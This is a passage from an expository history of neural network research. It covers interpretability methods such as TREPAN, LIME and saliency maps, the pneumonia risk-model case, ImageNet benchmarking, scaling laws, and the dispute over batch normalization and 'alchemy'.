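TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. But they described the networks less well than the fidelity figures suggest. On promoters, the tree and the network disagreed in 14.3% of cases. With only two possible answers, one of them had to be right each time. Since the network was 3 percentage points more accurate overall, only the network was right in about 8.7% of all cases, and only the tree in about 5.7%. The network made errors in just 9.4% of cases, so the tree failed to reproduce more than half of them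 and could not be relied on to show when the network would go wrong. By the same calculation, the heart disease tree did much better, reproducing about nine in ten of its network's errors.

It is also unclear how well people could understand the trees. Craven and Shavlik acknowledged that this is hard to measure, and they counted questions and symbols instead of testing readers. A typical tree for protein coding in Craven's thesis has only two questions. The first is whether at least 11 of 13 conditions hold, each about the presence or absence of a three-letter DNA "word". A biologist would recognise some of these, such as the absence of TAA, TAG and TGA, which mark the end of a protein. The second is whether at least 14 of 28 such conditions hold, and there are about 40 million ways to choose 14 of them.

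Craven later applied TREPAN to networks that had learned to predict where the stress falls, which was part of NETtalk's task. Trees with about 26 questions agreed with the networks on 91% of test cases. But the trees contain no information about hidden units. In Craven and Shavlik's words, TREPAN "simply uses the network as a black box", so it would work equally well on any other device that gives the same answers. It produces a functional account that is easier to read than the network.

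### Fuzzy rules as an exact translation

In *Are Artificial Neural Networks Black Boxes?* (1997), Benítez, Castro and Requena proved that a common type of network computes exactly the same function as a set of fuzzy rules, whose conditions can hold to any degree between 0 and 1. They argued that networks therefore no longer had to be considered black boxes.

The proof depends on a convenient property of the sigmoid function σ. If a and b are degrees of truth, define a new way of combining them:

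a ∗ b = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

Then σ(x + y) = σ(x) ∗ σ(y), so a unit's weighted sum can be split into a separate condition for each input. In the earlier unit with three weights of 2 and a bias of −3, when two inputs are on, the condition for each active input holds to degree σ(2) = 0.88. The condition for the inactive input holds to the neutral degree of 0.5, and the bias term to degree σ(−3) = 0.05. Combining the four values with ∗ gives 0.73, the unit's actual output.

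Benítez and colleagues' translation of a network into rules is correct and, unlike TREPAN's trees, loses nothing. Because it keeps every detail, a reader who didn't understand the network would not understand the rules either. Each hidden unit becomes one rule with a condition for every input, and each condition restates a weight that people could already read. NETtalk's hidden layer would become 80 rules with 203 conditions each, or 16,240 conditions apart from the biases. Even a short rule of this kind does not mean what an if-then rule normally means, because the operation that combines its conditions is neither "and" nor "or".

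### The pneumonia study

The most influential argument for readable models came from a medical study in the mid-1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Rich Caruana, who worked on the study, recalled in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that a neural network was the most accurate of the many models they trained, but that they decided it was too dangerous to use on patients.

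Their reason came from a different model, a program that learned rules from the same data. It was less accurate, but people could read its rules, and one was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. As Caruana (2017) explained in a talk, hospitals therefore treated these patients aggressively, often in intensive care, and people with asthma also tended to seek help sooner. If pneumonia killed 10% of patients without asthma, and intensive care cut the death rate among those with asthma from 20% to 5%, asthma would appear in the records to halve the risk. A hospital that used those records to decide whom to send home would take away from patients with asthma the care that had lowered their risk.

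More of the usual testing would not have revealed the problem, because a network that learned the pattern would have scored higher. The pattern was real and held equally for the patients set aside for testing, because they had received the same treatment.

Caruana inferred that if the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the network probably had too, but nobody had found the pattern in the network itself. Researchers could have checked by switching the asthma input from "no" to "yes" for a number of patients and seeing whether the predicted risk fell, but they would first have had to suspect asthma. Caruana worried mainly about other bad patterns that the network might have learned and the rule learner had missed. According to slides on the case by Verma and Gill (2021), the team chose logistic regression, which adds up one weighted term per feature, because they could easily adjust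 the weight for asthma.

This was a sensible decision, but a less accurate model misjudges more patients, and nobody knows whether the network's hidden faults would have harmed more people. The study shows that a model can test well and still contain a dangerous error, but not that readable models are safer in general, since a readable model can also contain a bad pattern that nobody questions.

### Explaining one decision at a time

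A decision tree with 15 questions could describe a network for diagnosing heart disease fairly well, but it is very unlikely to do the same for one that recognises thousands of kinds of object in photographs. An alternative is to explain a single decision, as Stephen Gallant had done in an early medical system that Baron describes. To justify a conclusion, the system listed the inputs that supported it, strongest first, until the remaining inputs could not have changed the result. Doctors judged the resulting rules "reasonable".

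Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) combined this idea with TREPAN's use of queries in a method called LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. To explain a network's classification of a photograph, LIME divides the photograph into patches and makes many copies with different patches blanked out. It runs the copies through the network, gives more weight to those closest to the original, and fits a simple weighted sum that predicts the network's output from which patches are present. The patches with the largest weights are the explanation. In one demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies on photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow, and LIME's explanation highlighted the snow.

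Such an explanation would leave out part of the three-input unit's rule. With the first two inputs on and the third off, the unit's output is 0.73. Removing either active input lowers the output to 0.27, and removing both lowers it to 0.05. If all four versions count equally, the best weighted sum gives each active input a weight of 0.34. That is a fair summary of this case, but it doesn't show that the third input could have replaced either of the others, whereas TREPAN would have found the two-of-three rule.

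Saliency maps, which address a similar question, colour each pixel of an image by how much it matters to the output. Most methods calculate this by passing signals back through the network, much as backpropagation does in training. The simplest version uses the slope of the output with respect to each pixel. This can mislead, because the slope is small when a unit is near its maximum. In the three-input unit, the slope for each input falls from 0.39 when two inputs are on to 0.09 when all three are, even though the evidence is stronger.

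In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) gave these methods a very easy test. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and compared the maps before and after. Since this erases what the network learned, a map that explains what it learned should change a great deal. Maps based on the plain slope did change, but those from some other popular methods barely did. The maps that barely changed mostly traced edges in the image, and they looked convincing because people expect a good classifier to use an object's edges.

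TREPAN would have passed this test easily, because its tree has to match the network's answers, and a network with random weights gives different ones. Craven and Shavlik also reported how often their trees disagreed with the network. Researchers using saliency maps had too often relied on whether the picture looked right. Cynthia Rudin had already raised this objection in Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (2016), saying that a complex model allows many explanations and asking whether people just pick the one they want to be correct. She preferred to build models from readable rules in the first place, at least for medicine and prison sentencing.

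Zachary Lipton took nearly the opposite view in the same article. He argued that with enormous datasets researchers could resist the urge to interpret and "place faith in empirical success", because a model that people can follow may have to ignore much of what the data contains. But when Dmitry Malioutov of IBM offered an insurance company an accurate neural network and a less accurate set of rules, the company chose the rules, even though it had strong mathematicians and cared about every percentage point.

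## ImageNet and scaling laws: measuring networks by their errors

Lipton's advice to put faith in empirical success was much like what the statistician Leo Breiman had argued in 2001, and most of the field already worked that way when Lipton gave it. Researchers compared networks by their errors on shared test sets and kept whatever lowered them. From 2020 they could also use formulas to predict the errors of networks that nobody had built yet.

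### Breiman's two cultures

Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001) pictured nature as a black box that takes in inputs, such as today's weather, and produces an outcome, such as tomorrow's ozone level. Statisticians in the "data modeling" culture assume a mechanism inside the box, often a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. They estimate the weights from data and interpret them as information about nature. People in the "algorithmic modeling" culture treat the mechanism as unknown and look for any function, including a neural network, that predicts outcomes well on data reserved for testing. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture and 2% to the second.

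He objected that the first culture draws conclusions about the model's mechanism, which may differ from nature's. In one study of faculty salaries, a statistician fitted a weighted sum of 25 variables and found a statistically significant weight for gender. People accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination, although nobody had established that a weighted sum described salaries properly. A model is less likely to pass by accident when it is tested for accuracy on new data.

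The best predictors, however, were hard to understand. On a letter-recognition task, a single decision tree had an error rate of 12.4%, while a "forest" of many trees that vote on the answer had an error rate of 3.4%. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and forests an F. His advice was to go for accuracy first and "then try to understand why".

He also had a reason to distrust explanations drawn from a fitted model. He once trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data from different random weights and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error, each giving a different picture of the data. Such variation makes it harder to explain a network by its structure, though perhaps less so than it seems, because NETtalk's weights also differed from run to run while its grouping of letters and sounds hardly changed.

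In the discussion published with the article, David Cox replied that predictive success is not the primary basis for choosing a model. In the pneumonia study, the researchers judged the most accurate model too dangerous to use, which supports his view.

### Competition as a method

Accuracy is a useful standard only if everyone measures it the same way. The American defence research agency DARPA introduced a common way to measure it in the late 1980s, after AI researchers had promised for years to solve language translation or object recognition and failed. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes how the agency replaced these grand claims with concrete tasks, public training data and a score on data the competitors had not seen.

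Donoho (2023) argues in *Data Science at the Singularity* that the real cause of recent progress in AI is such competitions, together with the sharing of data and code. A researcher can download a rival's program, rerun it within minutes, change something and see whether the score improves. Good ideas therefore spread quickly, and nobody needs a theory of why they work. Donoho, a statistician trained in mathematics, admits that he at first found it hard to accept that a whole scientific community could rely on this process.

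He goes further and suggests that deep learning was replaceable, and that other methods would have improved in a similar way with the same competitions and the same billions of dollars. The claim is hard to test because nobody has made that investment. It also doesn't explain why networks won by so much in 2012, when their rivals had been through years of the same kind of competition. But he is surely right that deep learning succeeded partly because of how people worked, which no study of a network's weights would reveal.

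### The 2012 ImageNet result

In the ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, including 90 breeds of dog. The organisers had collected the images from the web and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the labels. A program could make five guesses per image, and its top-5 error was the share of images for which none of the five matched the label. The rule allowed for photographs that show several things, but it had odd results. In an example from Freiesleben and Zezulka, the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" count as correct for a picture of a miniature schnauzer, while a list that has "standard schnauzer", "giant schnauzer" and "street sign" but lacks "miniature schnauzer" counts as an error, even if the dog is sitting in a street.

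Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton described their entry, AlexNet, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). In a convolutional layer, each unit receives only a small patch of the image. AlexNet's first layer uses patches of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so each unit has 363 weights. A grid of units shares these weights, and each unit applies them to a different patch, so the grid detects one pattern wherever it occurs. The layer has 96 grids and needs fewer than 35,000 weights. Four more convolutional layers follow, then two layers whose units connect to every unit in the layer below, and then one output per class.

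The network had about 60 million parameters but was trained on only 1.2 million images. Krizhevsky and his colleagues kept it from memorising them by randomly altering the images and using dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in certain layers at each training step. Training took five to six days on two graphics processors.

AlexNet's top-5 error was 15.3%, while the runner-up, which used hand-designed image features, had an error of 26.2%. AlexNet's result came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had also trained on extra images. A single network had an error of about 18%, still low enough to win easily.

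Krizhevsky and his colleagues justified most of their design choices by their effect on error. The table gives some of the effects they reported on top-1 error, which counts only the network's first guess.

| Design choice | Change in top-1 error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Spreading a larger network over two processors | −1.7 |
| Damping a unit when units for other patterns at the same place are very active | −1.4 |
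| Randomly varying the colours of training images | more than −1 |
| Letting neighbouring regions overlap when summarising a layer's output | −0.4 |
| Removing one of the middle convolutional layers | about +2 |

These figures are useful to someone who wants to build AlexNet, but it is unclear how far they apply to anything else. Two years later, Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman tried the damping step from the second row in a deeper network, but left it out because it did not reduce the error. Without knowing what the step had done in AlexNet, nobody could have predicted where else it would help. Critics later compared this kind of trial and error to alchemy.

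Krizhevsky and his colleagues did look inside their network a little. They printed the patterns that the first layer detected and found that the half on one processor had learned mostly colourless edges, while the half on the other had learned mostly coloured blobs. This happened in every run, whatever the starting weights. They did not explain why, and the contest did not require them to. By 2015 the best top-5 error in the contest had fallen to 3.57%.

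### What the score measured

All this progress was measured on one set of test images, which researchers had used for years to choose between designs, a practice statisticians warn against. Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that theory called for locking test sets in a vault, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet. Networks might have come to suit those particular images without getting better at recognising objects.

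For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period as the originals, and gave Mechanical Turk workers the original instructions. Every network did worse on the new set, most by 11 to 14 percentage points. AlexNet's top-1 accuracy fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best network's fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

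But the order of the networks hardly changed. On average, each percentage point gained on the old test set corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one. If researchers had been fitting their designs to the old images, the later networks should have lost the most accuracy on the new set, but they lost slightly less than the earlier ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that reuse of the test set was unlikely to have caused the drop, although they could not exclude an effect that lowered every network's accuracy equally.

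They suspected that their images were slightly harder than the originals. Several workers had judged each image, and the share who agreed with the label indicates how easy it is. When the team used only the images with the most agreement, accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test set instead of 12 points lower. Although all the images were correctly labelled, the choice of which to include affected accuracy more than the difference between the best and worst networks designed since AlexNet.

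The team had tried to match the old and new images on this measure. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed why the matching failed, and compared it to sorting coins. If one pile of coins always lands heads and another is fair, a few of the fair coins may still land heads ten times in a row. Those coins have the same record as the first pile, but they are still fair. In the same way, some of the new images had received high agreement from about ten workers by luck. With 40 workers per image, average agreement was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

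An accuracy of 83% depends on the test images and the people who chose them as well as on the network. Rankings of networks are much more reliable. Hardt reports that networks from the ImageNet years rank in the same order when researchers retrain them on ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images made to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. A reliable ranking is enough for choosing between networks, which was the contest's purpose.

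Ranking networks by their errors does not show what the better network does better. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), networks seem to get part of their accuracy from features specific to ImageNet that people do not notice. By then, errors in the labels also limited what a ranking could measure. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), human annotators on average preferred a network's prediction to the official label, so a network that agreed with the labels more often might only be better at reproducing the labellers' habits.

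### Scaling laws

Language models made it possible to measure error without labellers. A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error, called the loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A model that always assigned the right token a probability of ¼ would have a loss of 1.39.

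Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. When data and training time were not the limiting factor, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N in a very simple way:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

With 100 million parameters the formula gives a loss of 2.83, and with a billion it gives 2.38. Each tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84. Halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. Similar formulas relate the loss to the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and to the amount of computing, with an exponent of 0.050.

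The formula describes the inside of the network only by its number of parameters. Kaplan and colleagues tested how much this left out by changing the network's shape while keeping its size about the same. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The theorems about depth don't imply a larger difference here, because they concern functions chosen to need depth. Models with fewer than two layers, however, did not fit the trend.

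Scaling laws are the strongest functional account of neural networks so far. They use small experiments to predict a measurement on a larger network before it is built, which no structural account could do. They are also easy to get wrong. Kaplan and colleagues inferred that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this approach and trained several of the largest models on about 300 billion tokens each, regardless of the model's size.

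Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that most of these models were too big for the amount of text they had read. From more than 400 training runs they fitted a formula that also includes D, the number of training tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because no model can predict text with certainty. The second term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. Training takes roughly 6ND operations, so on a fixed computing budget, a larger model must be trained on less text. As *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains, α and β are nearly equal, and in that case the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same for every budget. With ten times the computing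 power, the best model should then have about 3.2 times the parameters and be trained on about 3.2 times the text.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to the team's results on a public collection of web text, setting the two exponents equal. This gave E = 1.87, A = 521, B = 1,488 and α = β = 0.353. The table applies these values to Gopher, a large model from 2021, and to Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues built with about as much computing to test their conclusion.

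| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Cost of finite size | Cost of finite text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.05 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.08 | 2.02 |

The predicted gain is small, but Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher.

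Hoffmann and colleagues traced the earlier advice, to increase model size faster than the amount of text, partly to how Kaplan and colleagues had set the learning rate. Developers usually shrink the learning rate gradually over a training run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model and read off losses partway through, when the learning rate was still too high for a run of that length. This made training on less text look worse than it was. The data fitted a smooth curve either way, so nobody could have found the mistake from the formula alone.

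The newer formula has limits too. Hoffmann and colleagues' own fit, made on different text, gave 40 billion parameters as the best size for Gopher's compute budget, while their other two methods gave larger values. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well the formula predicts large runs from small ones, and found that its predictions get worse the further one extrapolates. Even a correct prediction would cover only average loss, so a developer could not use it to determine whether the model could do arithmetic.

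### Why a power law?

One proposed explanation for why such a simple formula holds over such a wide range is based on the geometry of the data. Each photograph of a face turning from left to right contains thousands of pixels, but only the angle of the face varies, so the photographs lie along a curve in the space of all possible images. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020), Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan supposed that real data lie on a surface with d dimensions, where d is far smaller than the number of input values.

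Their argument resembles the staircase construction for universal approximation. A network with N parameters can divide the d-dimensional surface into roughly N patches, each with a width proportional to N^(−1/d). If the network fits a flat piece to each patch, its error is proportional to the width squared. The loss is proportional to the square of the error, and therefore to N^(−4/d), so it falls more slowly with N when d is larger. An exponent of 0.076 would imply that text has about 53 dimensions.

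Sharma and Kaplan tested this on artificial tasks where one network learned to imitate another and they could control the number of dimensions. The exponents agreed well with 4/d. For real images and text the agreement was looser, and d is hard to measure when it is large. Yasaman Bahri and colleagues added better evidence in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021). Merging the classes of an image task into broader ones left the exponent unchanged, but adding noise to the images changed it considerably. This would be expected if the exponent depends on the shape of the input data rather than on how the data are labelled.

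*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), by Eric Michaud and colleagues, proposes instead that a network learns many separate skills, some needed much more often than others. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k², and the network learns the most common skills first. The values of 1/k² after the tenth add up to 0.095, and those after the hundredth to about 0.010. A network that can learn ten times as many skills therefore has about a tenth as much removable loss left, which is a power law with exponent 1. In general, frequencies proportional to 1/k^(α+1) give an exponent of α. In this model, the loss curve is smooth because it averages over many sudden improvements.

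Michaud and colleagues first built a task with these properties, made of many parity problems of unequal frequency. Networks learned each problem abruptly, while the total loss fell smoothly. In real language models, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly as models grew, but on others it fell gradually, which they attributed to those tokens needing several skills. They also grouped tokens by how each would change the model's weights in training. Some groups looked like skills, such as continuing a numbered list. The group sizes roughly followed the expected power law, but this is weak support because the sizes depend on the grouping method.

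The exponents for data offer another check. It takes a lot of text to supply enough examples of a rare skill, so the skills theory predicts a data exponent of α/(1 + α), which is always smaller than the parameter exponent α. For a parameter exponent of 0.076, this gives 0.071, but Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.095. In Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, the data exponent is the smaller one, as predicted, but the two are nearly equal, which fits the geometric theory somewhat better. Because the two teams' measurements disagree, they are weak evidence for either theory.

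A more recent explanation does refer to the inside of the network. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore argued that a language model represents far more features than its layers have dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. In a layer with m dimensions, the typical squared overlap is about 1/m, and the loss should fall in proportion to it for a wide range of feature frequencies. The open models they examined roughly followed this pattern. If developers increase depth in step with width, the number of parameters, N, grows as m³, so the loss should fall as N^(−0.33), close to the exponent of 0.353 in the fit above. If this is right, the power law may not require skills whose frequencies also follow a power law.

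All three theories can produce the observed curve, so fitting it again will not show which is right. That would require measuring something other than total loss, such as the dimension of text or the separate skills of a large model. So far, researchers have done this convincingly only on artificial tasks. In 2026, Simon and colleagues, including Michaud, still listed predicting scaling laws among ten open directions for a theory of deep learning.

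## Batch normalization and the dispute over machine learning as alchemy

Scaling laws predict how low a network's error will get if training goes well. Training very deep networks often went badly, and people relied on tricks to make it work. Batch normalization was one of the most successful. Its inventors also proposed an explanation for why it worked, and other researchers repeated it for about three years before anyone tested it properly.

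### The method

Networks usually learn from a small random group of examples at a time, called a mini-batch. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed adjusting each unit's weighted sum x by comparing it with the same unit's sums for the other examples in the mini-batch:

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γx̂ + β

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of x over the mini-batch, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training also adjusts γ and β, so the network can rescale the result, or undo the normalization, if that lowers the error.

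If a unit's sums for four examples are 2, 4, 6 and 8, their mean and variance are both 5. With γ = 1 and β = 0, batch normalization changes the sums to about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If all the unit's weights double, the sums become 4, 8, 12 and 16, but the normalized values stay the same. An example's normalized value depends on which other examples are in its mini-batch. If the last sum were 20 instead of 8, the first normalized value would be about −0.85 instead of −1.34. After training, the network uses fixed estimates of the mean and variance, so its output for one input no longer depends on the others.

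Ioffe and Szegedy tested the method on Inception, a network for the ImageNet task.

| Version of Inception | Training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| With batch normalization only | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| With batch normalization, 5 times the learning rate and other changes | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| With batch normalization, 30 times the learning rate and other changes | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

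Ioffe and Szegedy advertised a 14-fold reduction in training steps, but batch normalization alone reduced them by a factor of only 2.3. They also removed dropout, shuffled the examples more thoroughly and dropped the damping step that AlexNet had used. Another change, a higher learning rate, was only possible because of batch normalization. When they raised the learning rate fivefold in the original network, without batch normalization, its parameters grew until the computer could no longer represent them.

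### The first explanation

Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the improvement to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", which they defined as the change in the distribution of a network's activations caused by changes in its parameters during training. Each layer receives its inputs from the layer below, whose weights are also changing, so it has to keep readjusting. Fixing the mean and variance of those inputs should make the layer easier to train.

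Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation, that batch normalization helps by reducing shifts in the distribution of each layer's inputs during training, is plausible, but their evidence for it was thin. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, they plotted the inputs to one typical unit and found them much steadier with batch normalization. They also trained a version of Inception with sigmoid units, which had never done better than chance without batch normalization. With it, the network reached 69.8% accuracy. They took this as confirmation that reducing the shift made such training possible. But they had only switched batch normalization on and off, which changes several things at once, including how much the size of the weights matters. The result was therefore good evidence that batch normalization worked, but weak evidence that it worked by reducing the shift.

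Other researchers soon treated Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation as established. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) credited them with identifying "an important problem" in training deep networks and proposed another way to remove it.

### Rahimi and LeCun

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google said that machine learning had become alchemy. He was accepting a prize at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for an older paper he had written with Ben Recht. Batch normalization was one of his examples. "You sprinkle it between your layers and gradient descent goes faster," he said, as quoted in a University of Toronto lecture. He thought it was fine to use techniques that people don't understand, such as those behind his flight to the conference, but better to build on ones they do. He too assumed that batch normalization reduced internal covariate shift, and he asked whether his listeners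 didn't want to know why that reduction speeds up gradient descent.

According to Synced (2017), the speech prompted Yann LeCun of Facebook to respond. His *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* called the comparison insulting and wrong. LeCun argued that engineering had almost always come before theory, as when the lens and the telescope preceded optics and the steam engine preceded thermodynamics. He likened complaining that deep learning lacked a theory to criticising James Watt for not being Carnot. He also argued that theorists prefer to study simple things and take up a complicated one only when it has become useful.

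LeCun is right that steam engines and lenses came before the theories that explained them. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published his theory of such engines in 1824. People wore spectacles for about three centuries before Johannes Kepler explained how lenses form images.

But even without a general theory of heat engines, Watt improved the steam engine by finding out where it wasted steam, not just by trial and error. While repairing a model of Newcomen's engine in the 1760s, he measured how much steam it used and found that most of it went into reheating the cylinder, which cold water cooled at every stroke. He therefore condensed the steam in a separate vessel.

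The history of the lens also shows how a wrong explanation can hold people back. Isaac Newton concluded from his work on colour that telescopes with lenses would always produce coloured fringes, so he turned to mirrors. In the eighteenth century, opticians found that combining two kinds of glass removes most of the fringes. People usually keep trying when they know they don't understand something, but accepting a wrong explanation can make them stop. Batch normalization carried this risk too, because it came with an explanation that was later disputed, and so it supported Rahimi's argument better than he realised.

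LeCun also wrote that researchers had abandoned neural networks for over ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked, because no theorem guaranteed that training would converge. This is a good argument against demanding theorems first, but Rahimi and Recht had not meant to demand them. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), they explained that by rigor they mainly meant better experiments, controlled like those in physics, instead of "trying things until they work". They also had not intended "alchemy" as an insult. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) notes that alchemists apparently made many significant practical discoveries. Rahimi had also planned to say in the talk that batch normalization works amazingly well, but he panicked on stage and left the sentence out.

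They also had to correct one of their own examples. They had blamed gradient descent for a network that failed after a change in how the software rounded numbers. A colleague traced the failure to an ordinary bug. The new rounding had turned a setting of 0.999 into 1, which made the program divide by zero.

In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical approaches were important and said that "math for math's sake" would not help. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that newcomers could learn from, because skilled practitioners such as LeCun had intuitions they had not passed on. The two men disagreed less about theory than the exchange suggests, but LeCun's historical examples did not show whether the field was doing enough simple experiments.

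### Testing the explanation

A few months later, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues at MIT did such an experiment on batch normalization. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), they trained three versions of an image network: one without batch normalization, one with it, and one with it plus random noise added to the normalized values. The noise had a nonzero mean and its distribution changed at every training step, so each layer's inputs kept shifting, even more than in the network without batch normalization.

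The noisy version trained almost as well as the version with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than the plain network, so the advantage of batch normalization cannot come from stable inputs. Shifting inputs can still do harm, since the same amount of noise stopped the plain network from training at all, but a network with batch normalization tolerates them.

Ioffe and Szegedy might have meant something broader by "shift", so Santurkar and colleagues also measured how much updating the earlier layers changes the update to a later layer. In the XOR network from the beginning, for example, the first training step changed the weight from A to the output by −0.2. If the hidden units' weights and biases had been updated first, the same rule would have changed it by −0.068, because the output would already have been closer to the right answer. By this measure, batch normalization often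 increased the shift. A 25-layer network whose units only add had almost no shift without batch normalization. With it, the updates to a later layer computed before and after the earlier layers changed were almost unrelated, yet the network trained far better.

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalization makes the loss surface smoother. Gradient descent relies on the slope at the current weights, and if the slope changes abruptly nearby, a large step can raise the loss. They measured how much the slope changed as they moved the weights in the direction of a training step. Early in training, the change was up to nearly a hundred times smaller with batch normalization.

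They also proved a result about adding a single batch normalization layer. For one unit, let g be a list of m slopes, each showing how fast the loss changes with the unit's sum for one example in the mini-batch. With the layer added, the squared length of this list is at most

(γ²/σ²) × (‖g‖² − (sum of g)²/m − (g·x̂)²/m)

The first subtracted term removes the effect of raising all the sums together, and the second removes the effect of spreading them further apart, because normalization cancels both changes. If the sums are again 2, 4, 6 and 8, with γ = 1, and the loss depends only on the first, with g equal to (1, 0, 0, 0), then the squared length of g is 1. The subtracted terms are 0.25 and 0.45, which leaves 0.3, and dividing by the variance of 5 gives 0.06.

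This account is better supported than the first one, but it leaves much unexplained. The theorem compares two networks with the same weights at one moment, not throughout training. Santurkar and colleagues left out residual networks, a very common design in which the signal can skip layers, because these already had similar benefits. They did not explain why batch normalization also improves accuracy on new images, which rose from 80% to 83% in their network. They only suggested that a smoother surface might lead training to flatter low points.

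The evidence for smoothness is also incomplete, because nobody had changed the smoothness and left everything else alone. Santurkar and colleagues tried three other ways of rescaling the activations. All three smoothed the surface and helped training about as much as batch normalization, although they made the inputs shift more than in a plain network. This is further evidence against internal covariate shift, but the smoothness could be a side effect of whatever these methods have in common. *Normalization Techniques in Training DNNs* (2020) lists work on several other explanations, including one based on separating the length of a unit's weights from their direction.

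### Why the first explanation lasted

In 2016, Zachary Lipton had recommended faith in empirical success. Two years later, in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, he and Jacob Steinhardt used internal covariate shift as their first example of speculation presented as explanation (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018). They objected that Ioffe and Szegedy had never specified how to measure the shift, which left the claim too vague to be true or false. Yet a later paper called it "well-known" that internal covariate shift makes deep networks very hard to train. The name was also misleading, because in statistics covariate shift means that the inputs change while the correct answer for each input stays the same. Google Scholar nevertheless listed *Batch Normalization* first in searches for the term.

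Lipton and Steinhardt also criticised their own earlier papers, and they pointed out that speculation is harmless if authors label it. The inventors of dropout, for example, had compared it at length to sexual reproduction, but they did so in a section headed "Motivation", where readers would not mistake the comparison for a finding.

They suspected that the habit came from the field's success, which had encouraged an attitude that "strong results excuse weak arguments". Reviewers had little choice but to accept a paper that beat the best score, however it explained the result. The field was also growing so fast that many reviewers had little experience, and investors sometimes funded a company on the basis of a single paper. Benchmark competition made this worse, because a method could score well even if its inventor did not understand it. In one case, researchers had credited a series of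 improvements in language modelling to new network designs. A later team found that the gains came from better tuning, and that a design hardly modified since 1997 did best when all the designs were tuned equally well.

Some readers of early drafts replied that a faster, messier process might produce more progress overall. Lipton and Steinhardt agreed that it sometimes could, but thought careful work often takes only a few extra days of experiments. The noise experiment supports them, since it used a standard network and a small set of images. They also suggested that authors ask themselves whether they would rely on an explanation to make predictions or to get a system working. Internal covariate shift led Ioffe and Szegedy to a method that worked very well, so it would have passed the second part of that test, but its predictions failed.

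### The edge of stability

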